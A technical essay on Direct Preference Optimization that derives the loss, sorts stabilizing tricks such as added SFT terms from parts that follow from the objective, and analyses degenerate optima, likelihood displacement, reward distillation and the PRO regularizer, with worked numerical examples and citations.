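# Stabilizing tricks in preference optimization and what they hide about the objective

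## How preference losses work and what counts as a stabilizing trick

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response, and a dispreferred response, as judged by a person or another model. Developers usually apply preference optimization after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses.

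In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss, DPO, that trains the language model on a fixed set of pairs. DPO has many variants and remains in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a related method. Lambert judges that DPO leads to a solid model but probably not the best one.

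Many teams modify the basic preference loss by smoothing its labels, clipping its terms, adding a second loss or changing the reference model, and training often goes better as a result. Anyone who trains with such a loss, or judges a paper that uses one, then has to ask whether the change fixed the objective or hid a fault in it. Answering that takes a little mathematics.

### The probability of a response

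A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Natural logarithms give values in nats.

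A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139 nats. If every token becomes 5% less likely, the log-probability falls by about 10.3 nats, which makes the response about 28,500 times less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, any probability that the two responses in a pair lose between them must go to responses that nobody compared.

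### The objective behind the loss

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. Beta is the amount of reward needed to offset each nat of divergence.

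The penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which a policy trained on reward alone may exploit, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also uses it for other purposes, including keeping the output varied, coherent and on topic. The penalty would still be useful with a perfect reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, which is undesirable because the model would only ever produce one answer.

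The objective needs a reward, but the data contain only comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It makes the probability that the preferred response $y_w$ beats the dispreferred response $y_l$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

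Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of reward. The model also assumes that preferences follow a consistent order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and that annotators differ in ways that pairwise data cannot reveal.

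### DPO in four steps

Start by solving the objective. For any given prompt, a little algebra turns it into a constant minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions match, so that distribution is the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

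It is the reference model with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible in practice.

Next, turn the formula around and write the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

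Then put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is $\sigma(\beta h)$, where

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

is the log-ratio gap. It measures, in nats, how much further the policy has moved towards the preferred response than towards the dispreferred one, counting from the reference model. Beta times either log-ratio is the implicit reward of that response.

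Finally, put the trainable policy in the place of the unknown optimal one, and look for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

This takes about four lines of code, as Lambert shows in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The loss has no separate term for the KL penalty, and Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution, not on the way there. The substitution also depends on an assumption about the reference model, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes explicit.

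### What one gradient step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates these into a positive and a negative part. Both parts carry the same weight, $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is large when the policy orders the pair wrongly and small when it orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues prints the weight with its arguments swapped, which would make the steps largest on pairs that the policy already gets right. The formula in their main text is correct.)

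The default beta is 0.1. Training starts at $h = 0$ because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model.

| Gap h (nats) | Modelled chance that the preferred response wins | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight helps keep the model's output from degenerating. A simpler method raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight for every pair. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, the model produced a few words of text and then repeated "when" over and over.

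Although the loss pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the dispreferred response's down, a training step can lower both because the same parameters produce both responses. The loss still improves as long as the dispreferred response's log-probability falls further.

### What counts as a stabilizing trick

A stabilizing trick is a change to a loss or its training that makes it behave better but does not follow from the objective the method is said to optimize. The weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ stabilizes training, as the Reddit summaries show, but it is not a trick because it follows from the derivation.

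Beta is also part of the derivation, but the derivation doesn't fix its value, since the four steps work for any positive number. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes values around 0.1 as common practice, but found in its sweep that standard DPO did best near 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that. Tuning beta means choosing among objectives of the same form that differ in how strongly they penalize departure from the reference model.

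Optimizer settings are another category. The learning rate scales each step, and gradient-norm clipping shrinks the gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. Neither changes which policies minimize the loss, but both can affect which policy a finite training run produces. Clipping a log-ratio inside the loss, however, changes the loss itself.

A change of data alters the training pairs but not the loss formula. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators rated how strongly they preferred one response to the other, and the team trained only on pairs with a clear difference.

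One recipe can contain all of these. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) sets beta, a derived part of the loss, to 0.1. Its learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ is an optimizer setting, and its restriction to samples shorter than 8,192 tokens is a data choice. The team also used two tricks. It added an SFT term, the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response, with a coefficient of 0.2, and called it crucial for performance. It also removed the tokens that end a response from the loss for stability. This second change is a trick rather than data cleaning because the derived loss uses the log-probability of the whole response, including those tokens.

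The SFT term also best shows how much the label "trick" depends on what a paper claims. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (April 2024) added the term to DPO on empirical grounds. On a set of school math problems, the log-probability of preferred responses fell during plain DPO training but not when the term was included, which the paper suggested might explain the better results. On that evidence, the term was a stabilizing trick that appeared to work well.

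In May 2024, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) derived the SFT term from a different objective, in which the policy must do well against an adversarial reward model. That model has to fit the comparisons, but within that limit it gives the policy as little reward as possible relative to a baseline set of responses. This protects against high scores that the data do not support. Under certain regularity conditions, the order of the two optimizations can be swapped, and the steps that lead to DPO then yield the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the baseline responses. With the preferred responses as the baseline, this is the familiar SFT term. Its coefficient is beta times $\eta$, the weight on the policy's reward in the reward model's objective.

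The same term is therefore a derived part of one objective and an addition to another. Nor does the derivation automatically cover every use of the term. Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee for values of beta and $\eta$ that each shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so the coefficient shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pairs. Llama 3 used a fixed coefficient of 0.2 to stabilize DPO, and TeleChat2 later used the same value, which does not come from that proof. The term is still a trick in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026), which appeared more than two years after the derivation of a close relative. The paper justifies the term by its better results than plain DPO and divides it by the length of the response, which the derived version does not do.

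One workable test for whether a term is a trick is whether the derivation of the paper's stated objective still holds without it. If it does, the term is a trick, even if training fails without it. *GroupDPO* (2026), which extends DPO to groups of responses, reports that several of its methods collapsed after early gains when the SFT term was missing. The distinction matters for interpreting results. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that an SFT term strong enough to correct DPO's shortcomings comes to dominate the updates and tends to move the policy away from the reference model, contrary to DPO's original intent. If that happens, a high benchmark score is weak evidence for the objective in the paper's title.

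### Where tricks act

Stabilizing tricks act on the log-ratio gap, the absolute likelihood of the preferred response, or the reference model. The DPO loss depends only on the gap and keeps falling as the gap grows. Label smoothing, finite targets and clipping limit that growth or weaken the incentive for it.

The loss does not determine the absolute likelihood of the preferred response, because a shift common to both log-ratios cancels in the subtraction. It can therefore have degenerate optima, solutions that minimize the loss even though the model does not produce the preferred responses. SFT terms, penalties and floors constrain the likelihood directly.

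The reference model is the baseline for both log-ratios. Teams choose a different one, update it during training or drop it, and each choice changes what a given gap between them means. A plot of the DPO loss tracks only this gap, so teams have to plot the likelihood of the preferred response separately to see whether it falls.

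## Before training: which solutions the loss accepts

We can check a preference loss on paper before training with it. We write the loss as a function of the log-ratio gap $h$, find the gap that minimizes it, and then look for changes to the policy that leave the loss unchanged. For DPO, the minimizing gap is infinite on most real datasets, and one such change to the policy makes the preferred response very unlikely.

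### The best gap for a pair

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and a share $p$ of them prefer $y_w$. The average DPO loss on that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, so the best gap is

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of the preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the comparison function that minimizes the loss equals the log-odds. The log-odds are infinite when annotators always choose the same response.

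| Share preferring $y_w$ | Log-odds | Best gap at beta 0.1 (nats) | Best gap at beta 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A larger beta shrinks every finite gap in the table but leaves the infinite gap in the last row unchanged. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins every time only if its reward is infinitely higher. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty.

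This matters because unanimous pairs are common. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference data often contain one annotation per pair, or a few at most. With one annotation, a pair on which the public would split 60 to 40 is recorded as 100 to 0. Even ties can be recorded this way. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) examined UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of scored responses, and found equal scores in about 17% of its pairs. If such a pair carries a single label, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two equally scored responses grows.

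RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in principle those rewards could also grow without bound. In practice, a team can regularize the reward model or stop its training early, which keeps the rewards finite so that the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this safeguard. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' conclusion that DPO may learn under-regularized policies that converge to deterministic choices.

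### What beta still does

Fisch and colleagues write that beta can limit how fast the optimizer reaches the degenerate solution, but cannot change where it ends up. A small calculation shows how large the effect on speed can be. Take a pair with one label and let plain gradient descent move the gap directly, starting from zero. The gap then grows at the rate $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, and the time it needs to reach $h$ is

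$$t = \frac{\beta h + e^{\beta h} - 1}{\beta^2}$$

in units of step count times learning rate. At beta 0.1, a gap of 50 nats takes about 15,000 units and a gap of 100 nats takes 2.2 million. At beta 0.2, the gap at first grows twice as fast, yet it needs about 550,000 units to reach 50 nats, 36 times as long as before.

A real run with a large beta may well stop at a modest gap. But the slope of the loss never changes sign, so more training would have widened the gap. The modest gap is therefore partly due to when training stopped, even if a paper attributes it to beta alone. By contrast, when the reward is finite, beta determines the optimum of the RLHF objective, and longer training doesn't move it.

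### Two policies with the same loss

The gap is only one number, and a policy has many. Take a prompt with three possible outcomes: the preferred response, the dispreferred response, and an "unseen" response that stands for everything else the model might write. Here are a reference model and two policies, with beta at 0.1 wherever the loss needs it:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unseen | $h$ (nats) | DPO loss | KL from reference |
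|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.50 | 0.493 | 0.58 |
| P2 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.9909 | 4.50 | 0.493 | 2.24 |

The reference model gives the two labelled responses equal probability, so the gap is the log of their ratio under the policy. That ratio is 90 under both P1 and P2, so the gap is $\ln 90 = 4.50$ for each. Both labelled responses are 100 times less likely under P2 than under P1, which lowers both log-probabilities by 4.6 nats but leaves the loss unchanged.

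Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. They also give a reason to expect a downward shift. After SFT, a model gives both labelled responses far more probability than it gives to meaningless text, so both probabilities can fall a long way, and once the gap is wide, nothing in the loss raises them again.

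The objective DPO is derived from does distinguish between the two policies. If the preferred response has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence is 0.84 for P1 and −0.21 for P2. The untrained reference model scores 0.45, so by this measure P2 is worse than no training.

That verdict depends on the reward of the unseen response, which nobody has rated. P2 is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, under which the unseen response would beat the preferred one 65% of the time. The comparisons in the dataset don't contradict this. Calling P2 degenerate therefore relies on knowledge from outside the data that a random unseen text is usually worse than a response someone chose.

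The loss also underdetermines the solution when the best gap is finite. If 61% of annotators prefer the first response, the best gap at beta 0.1 is 4.50 nats, and P1 and P2 both minimize the loss. A finite target, such as the one in the IPO loss, therefore doesn't favor either one.

### When all the pairs are disjoint

Fisch and colleagues assume that no response appears in more than one pair, that each pair has one label, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any positive beta, every global minimizer of the DPO loss has an infinite log-ratio gap on every training pair (Proposition 1).

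Because the pairs share no responses, the loss splits into separate terms $-\log\sigma(\beta h_i)$, and the policy can adjust each gap $h_i$ without changing the others. Each term approaches zero only as its gap goes to infinity.

Corollary 1 describes these minimizers, on the further assumption that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between zero and one. An infinite gap then requires an infinite ratio between the policy's own two probabilities. Since the preferred response's probability cannot exceed one, the dispreferred response's probability must be zero. Nothing else follows about the preferred response except that its probability is above zero. A policy is a global minimizer, in the limit, exactly when it

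- puts all its probability outside the set of dispreferred responses, and
- gives every preferred response some positive probability, however small.

In the example, a policy of (0.90, 0, 0.10) qualifies, and so does (0.000001, 0, 0.999999).

Gaps can grow without limit even when the pairs are not disjoint. Suppose A beats B in one pair and B beats C in another. Both gaps can still grow without limit, but B must then become negligible next to A, even though it won a comparison. The best gaps are all finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, as happens when labels conflict or preferences run in a circle. A dataset with one label per pair and fresh responses for each prompt has no such chains.

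The assumption of separate parameters is less realistic, because a language model's shared weights prevent it from setting each probability independently. Fisch and colleagues reply that the setting is closer to reality than it looks, since policies have billions of parameters, far more than there are training pairs. A better objection is that the corollary includes good policies as well as bad ones. It only describes which policies the loss accepts, so a training run that starts from a sensible model might still reach a sensible policy.

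To show that it might not, Fisch and colleagues analyze a bag-of-words model, which has one score per word and ignores word order. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all four words start out equally likely, and "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat". Training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". The scores of "the" and "sat" don't change because both words appear in both sentences, so these words become less likely as "cat" becomes more likely. By the time the gap between the scores of "cat" and "dog" reaches 10 nats, the probability of "the cat sat" has fallen from 1.6% to 0.004%, and that of "cat cat cat" has risen to 96%.

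Fisch and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern for such models, with probability moving to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response. They also prove that, in this model, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training. The probability itself can rise for a while, and in the example it climbs to 2.2% before it falls. The decline is faster when the two responses are similar, so early stopping trades off damage on similar pairs against underfitting on distinct ones. Real language models take context into account and needn't behave like this, but the example shows that sharing parameters isn't enough to prevent it.

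### Taking the target from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' remedy brings back the reward model. They train one on the preference data, score both responses in each pair, and fit the policy's implicit reward difference to the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta h\big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$, in either order. This is reward distillation. The optimal gap is now the score difference divided by beta, which is finite because the scores are, so beta again determines where the optimum lies.

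They prove that a policy that minimizes this loss also solves the RLHF objective for the same reward, provided that the training pairs cover every possible pair of responses and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The result depends on that coverage. If a team distills only on the labelled pairs, the loss depends only on $h$, and P1 and P2 again get the same value.

A "pessimistic" version deals with that by looking for the policy that does best under the least favourable of several plausible reward models. In practice, this adds a KL term in the opposite direction from the usual one, averaged over the reference model's responses rather than the policy's. This term is 1.41 for P1 and 5.32 for P2, because P2 gives almost no probability to some responses that the reference model would often give.

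Fisch and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small PaLM 2 model. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, while the reward model used as judge tended to favour longer summaries. Where longer summaries won half the time or less, every method with distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the best was generally a pessimistic version with five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. Nath and colleagues object that such a set of reward models needs careful construction, which limits its practical use. Where longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimism without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

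On dialogue data without an artificial bias, distillation mattered much less. A Gemini judge preferred the distilled model to the SFT model 65.6% of the time, and preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 64.2% of the time. The infinite optimum evidently did DPO little harm here. The team tried values of beta from 0.01 to 100 and used validation data to choose among models, which may have stopped the runs well before the gaps grew extreme.

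### If annotators could compare everything

The loss leaves the policy underdetermined because the data has no comparisons between the preferred response and the unseen one. The preferred response beats the unseen one 52% of the time under P1's implicit reward and 35% of the time under P2's. Enough comparisons between those two responses would rule out at least one of the policies.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss has a unique optimum when it averages over true preference probabilities, rather than a finite set of labels, and every response has some chance of entering a comparison. At this optimum, the policy's implicit reward predicts the correct average win rate for each response against a randomly sampled opponent. Shifting two responses' log-probabilities by the same amount from there raises the loss, because it changes their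 predicted win rates against the other responses.

The DPO loss accepts P2 on a dataset of labelled pairs but not on complete data, so part of the problem comes from the missing data rather than the DPO formula. This conclusion has two limits.

The gap can be infinite even with full coverage. Chen and colleagues' proof relies on strict convexity, which rules out a second optimum but doesn't guarantee that a finite one exists. If annotators always prefer one response to all others, the optimal gap between it and the others is infinite, and the policy converges to always giving that response. This is the deterministic outcome that worried Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, though here the probability goes to a response that annotators like.

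The optimum also depends on how the developers sample the responses, unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under that model, log-odds add up, so if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no reward function can reproduce all three rates. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model doesn't remove this error. The policy has to compromise, and Chen and colleagues show that the sampling determines which compromise it reaches, even with infinite data.

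Real datasets fall far short of full coverage. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already argued that neither DPO nor IPO handles the KL penalty properly, because the preference data do not cover the same responses as the reference distribution. Guo and colleagues work out which part of the loss is affected.

### The regularizer inside the DPO loss

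For a single pair, a few lines of algebra split the loss in two:

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h) = -\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\beta h + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(\beta h)\big) + \log 2$$

The KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\beta h)$. When Guo and colleagues average this over all pairs, the first part becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

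where $s(y)$ is the average win rate of a response minus one half. They call it the optimizer, since it raises the probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers the rest. The KL part is the regularizer. It is smallest when the policy has the same log-ratio for both responses, and it doesn't involve the preference labels.

If a pair has one label, the optimizer pushes the gap outwards with a constant slope of $\beta/2$. The regularizer pulls back with a slope that rises towards $\beta/2$ but never reaches it, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

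The scores $s(y)$ average to zero, so shifting all labelled responses by the same amount leaves the optimizer unchanged, and only the regularizer can fix their absolute level. The regularizer does this when it covers all pairs of possible responses, because it is then zero only if the policy equals the reference model. When it covers only labelled pairs, it depends only on the gap within each pair, so it cannot fix that level. In the example, the labelled pair contributes 0.025 to the regularizer under both P1 and P2. The two pairs that involve the unseen response would add 0.018 for P1 and 0.184 for P2, but standard DPO leaves them out.

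The regularizer uses no labels, so it can include unlabelled responses without further annotation. Guo and colleagues apply it to all responses with a coefficient $\alpha$ and keep the optimizer term on the labelled data. At any optimum of this loss, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio of policy to reference probability. Responses that won more than half their comparisons have a higher ratio, and those that lost more than half have a lower one. P1 fits this pattern, with ratios of 2 for the preferred response, 0.9 for the unseen one and 0.02 for the dispreferred one. P2 does not, because its ratio is 0.02 for the preferred response and 9.9 for the unseen one.

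### One stand-in for all unseen responses

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues merge all the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the sum of the labelled responses' probabilities, which DPO already computes. They call the resulting loss proximalized preference optimization (PRO). The merger doesn't change the optimal probabilities of the labelled responses, and an optimum is guaranteed to exist if $\alpha$ is large enough.

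For pairwise data, one setting of PRO amounts to ordinary DPO with added made-up comparisons in which the hyper response ties with every labelled response. The ties supply the missing chains of wins, so all the gaps are finite. The preferred response beats the dispreferred one, which sometimes "beats" the hyper response, which sometimes "beats" the preferred one. With half the sampling weight on the hyper response and beta at 0.1, the optimum in the three-response example has a gap of 10.6 nats and gives the preferred response a probability of 99.9%.

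The ties are assumed, not declared by annotators, and the weight on them is a choice, much like the strength of a prior. Merging the unseen responses into one hyper response also means that PRO fixes their total probability but not how they share it. Guo and colleagues consider this minor because most unseen responses start with extremely low probabilities. But when responses run to hundreds of tokens, the labelled ones hold almost no probability and the hyper response holds nearly all of it, so the fixed total barely limits any single unseen response. In that case, PRO still controls the probability of each labelled response, which it anchors to that response's probability in the reference model.

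Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue data with beta at 0.1. Under DPO, responses grew much longer during training and the win rate fell, while under PRO both stayed steady. They interpreted the growing length as a sign of underdetermination. But average length also rose from 114 to 236 under KTO, which scores responses one at a time and should not have that problem, so the growth must have other causes too.

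With beta tuned for each method on Mistral-7B, PRO scored 29.0 on the instruction-following test IFEval, against 19.2 for DPO. On the science questions of ARC, PRO scored slightly lower than DPO, at 61.3 against 61.8.

The PRO paper's clearest evidence for the regularizer comes from a test on single responses marked good or bad, with 99% of the good ones removed. With $\alpha$ at 2.5, the PRO model produced repeated and meaningless tokens and won 5.6% of comparisons. Raising beta tenfold and then a hundredfold did not fix this. Raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% achieved with the full dataset.

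## During training: why the preferred response becomes less likely, and when that does harm

A DPO run can lower its loss steadily while the preferred responses become far less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a clear example from training GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The values are average log-probabilities in nats.

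| Epoch | Preferred | Dispreferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The difference widens by 117 nats. At a beta of 0.1, a pair whose log-ratio gap has grown that much has a loss of about 0.00001, so the run looks nearly perfect to anyone who watches only the loss and the gap. Meanwhile the preferred responses fall by 61 nats on average, and a drop of that size makes a response more than $10^{26}$ times less likely. A thousand epochs is much longer than a normal run, but the preferred responses had already fallen by 33 nats by epoch 100.

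*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over a training run that reduces the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

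### Which curves to log

Monitoring training requires at least four curves: the log-probability of the preferred response, the log-probability of the rejected response, the loss, and the log-ratio gap. The last two track only the difference between the responses. All four are worth plotting on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. If the log-probability of preferred responses also falls on held-out pairs, the model has moved away from that kind of answer, not just from the texts it trained on.

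Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, plotted the log-probabilities of held-out preferred and dispreferred responses for two models trained on summaries of Reddit posts. Both responses became more likely under Mistral 7B and less likely under Llama-3 8B, while the gap between their log-probabilities widened in both runs. The Mistral result would be more worrying if the dispreferred responses were unsafe, because training made them more likely.

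If the training code logs implicit rewards instead, a negative value for the preferred response means the policy gives that response a lower probability than the reference model does. Some code also averages log-probabilities over tokens, as the TRL library does for the IPO loss, and averaging makes a large fall in the response's total log-probability look small.

We should expect the likelihood of preferred responses to fall somewhat when they resemble the reference model's own output. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this explanation to a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues. But the average covers everything the reference model writes, so the likelihood of preferred responses could still rise while that of dispreferred ones falls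 further. Looking at a single training step shows why it often doesn't rise.

### How one step can lower both responses

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step adds $C(g_w - g_l)$ to the parameters, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that step:

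$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response depends on the gradient of the other. The preferred response falls when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, and the dispreferred response rises when it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$. Either way, the gap grows by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

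Suppose the preferred response's gradient has length 3, the dispreferred response's gradient has length 4, and their cosine similarity is 0.9. Their inner product is 10.8, which is more than the preferred gradient's squared length, $3^2 = 9$. The preferred response's log-probability then falls by $1.8C$ nats, the dispreferred response's falls by $5.2C$, and the gap grows by $3.4C$. If the gradients had equal length, their inner product could not exceed the squared length, so neither response could move the wrong way. A response can therefore move the wrong way only when the gradients point in similar directions and differ in length. Yuan and colleagues found that the dispreferred gradient is often the longer one, which makes a fall in both responses more likely than a rise in both.

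One reason the gradients point the same way is that the two responses share words. In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were the single tokens "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", the preferred response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

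In those continuations, the loss pushes the same word up in one context and down in a nearly identical one, and the shared weights carry each push over to the other context. A push is stronger where the model is less sure of the word. If the model is less sure of "sentiment" after "Negative" than after "Positive", the downward push outweighs the upward one. Yuan and colleagues assume this ordering without proving it, and show that one step then leaves the preferred response unchanged before the differing word, makes it more likely at that word, and makes it less likely at every shared word afterwards.

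The first-order formula doesn't explain every result, even in this experiment. The preferred responses with shared endings became less likely, although the measured gradients met the formula's condition for them to become more likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation was too loose.

### Similar responses and similar embeddings

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the vectors a language model uses to compute its probabilities. At each position, the network turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W$. A token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

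For single-token responses, a DPO step moves the prompt's hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Each token's logit then rises or falls according to how well its unembedding aligns with that direction. If the two responses are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may align only weakly with the preferred token's unembedding.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (0, −1). Each unit of movement lowers the logit of "Never" by 1, raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, and leaves the logit of "No" unchanged. "No" therefore loses probability whenever "Yes" is more likely than "Never".

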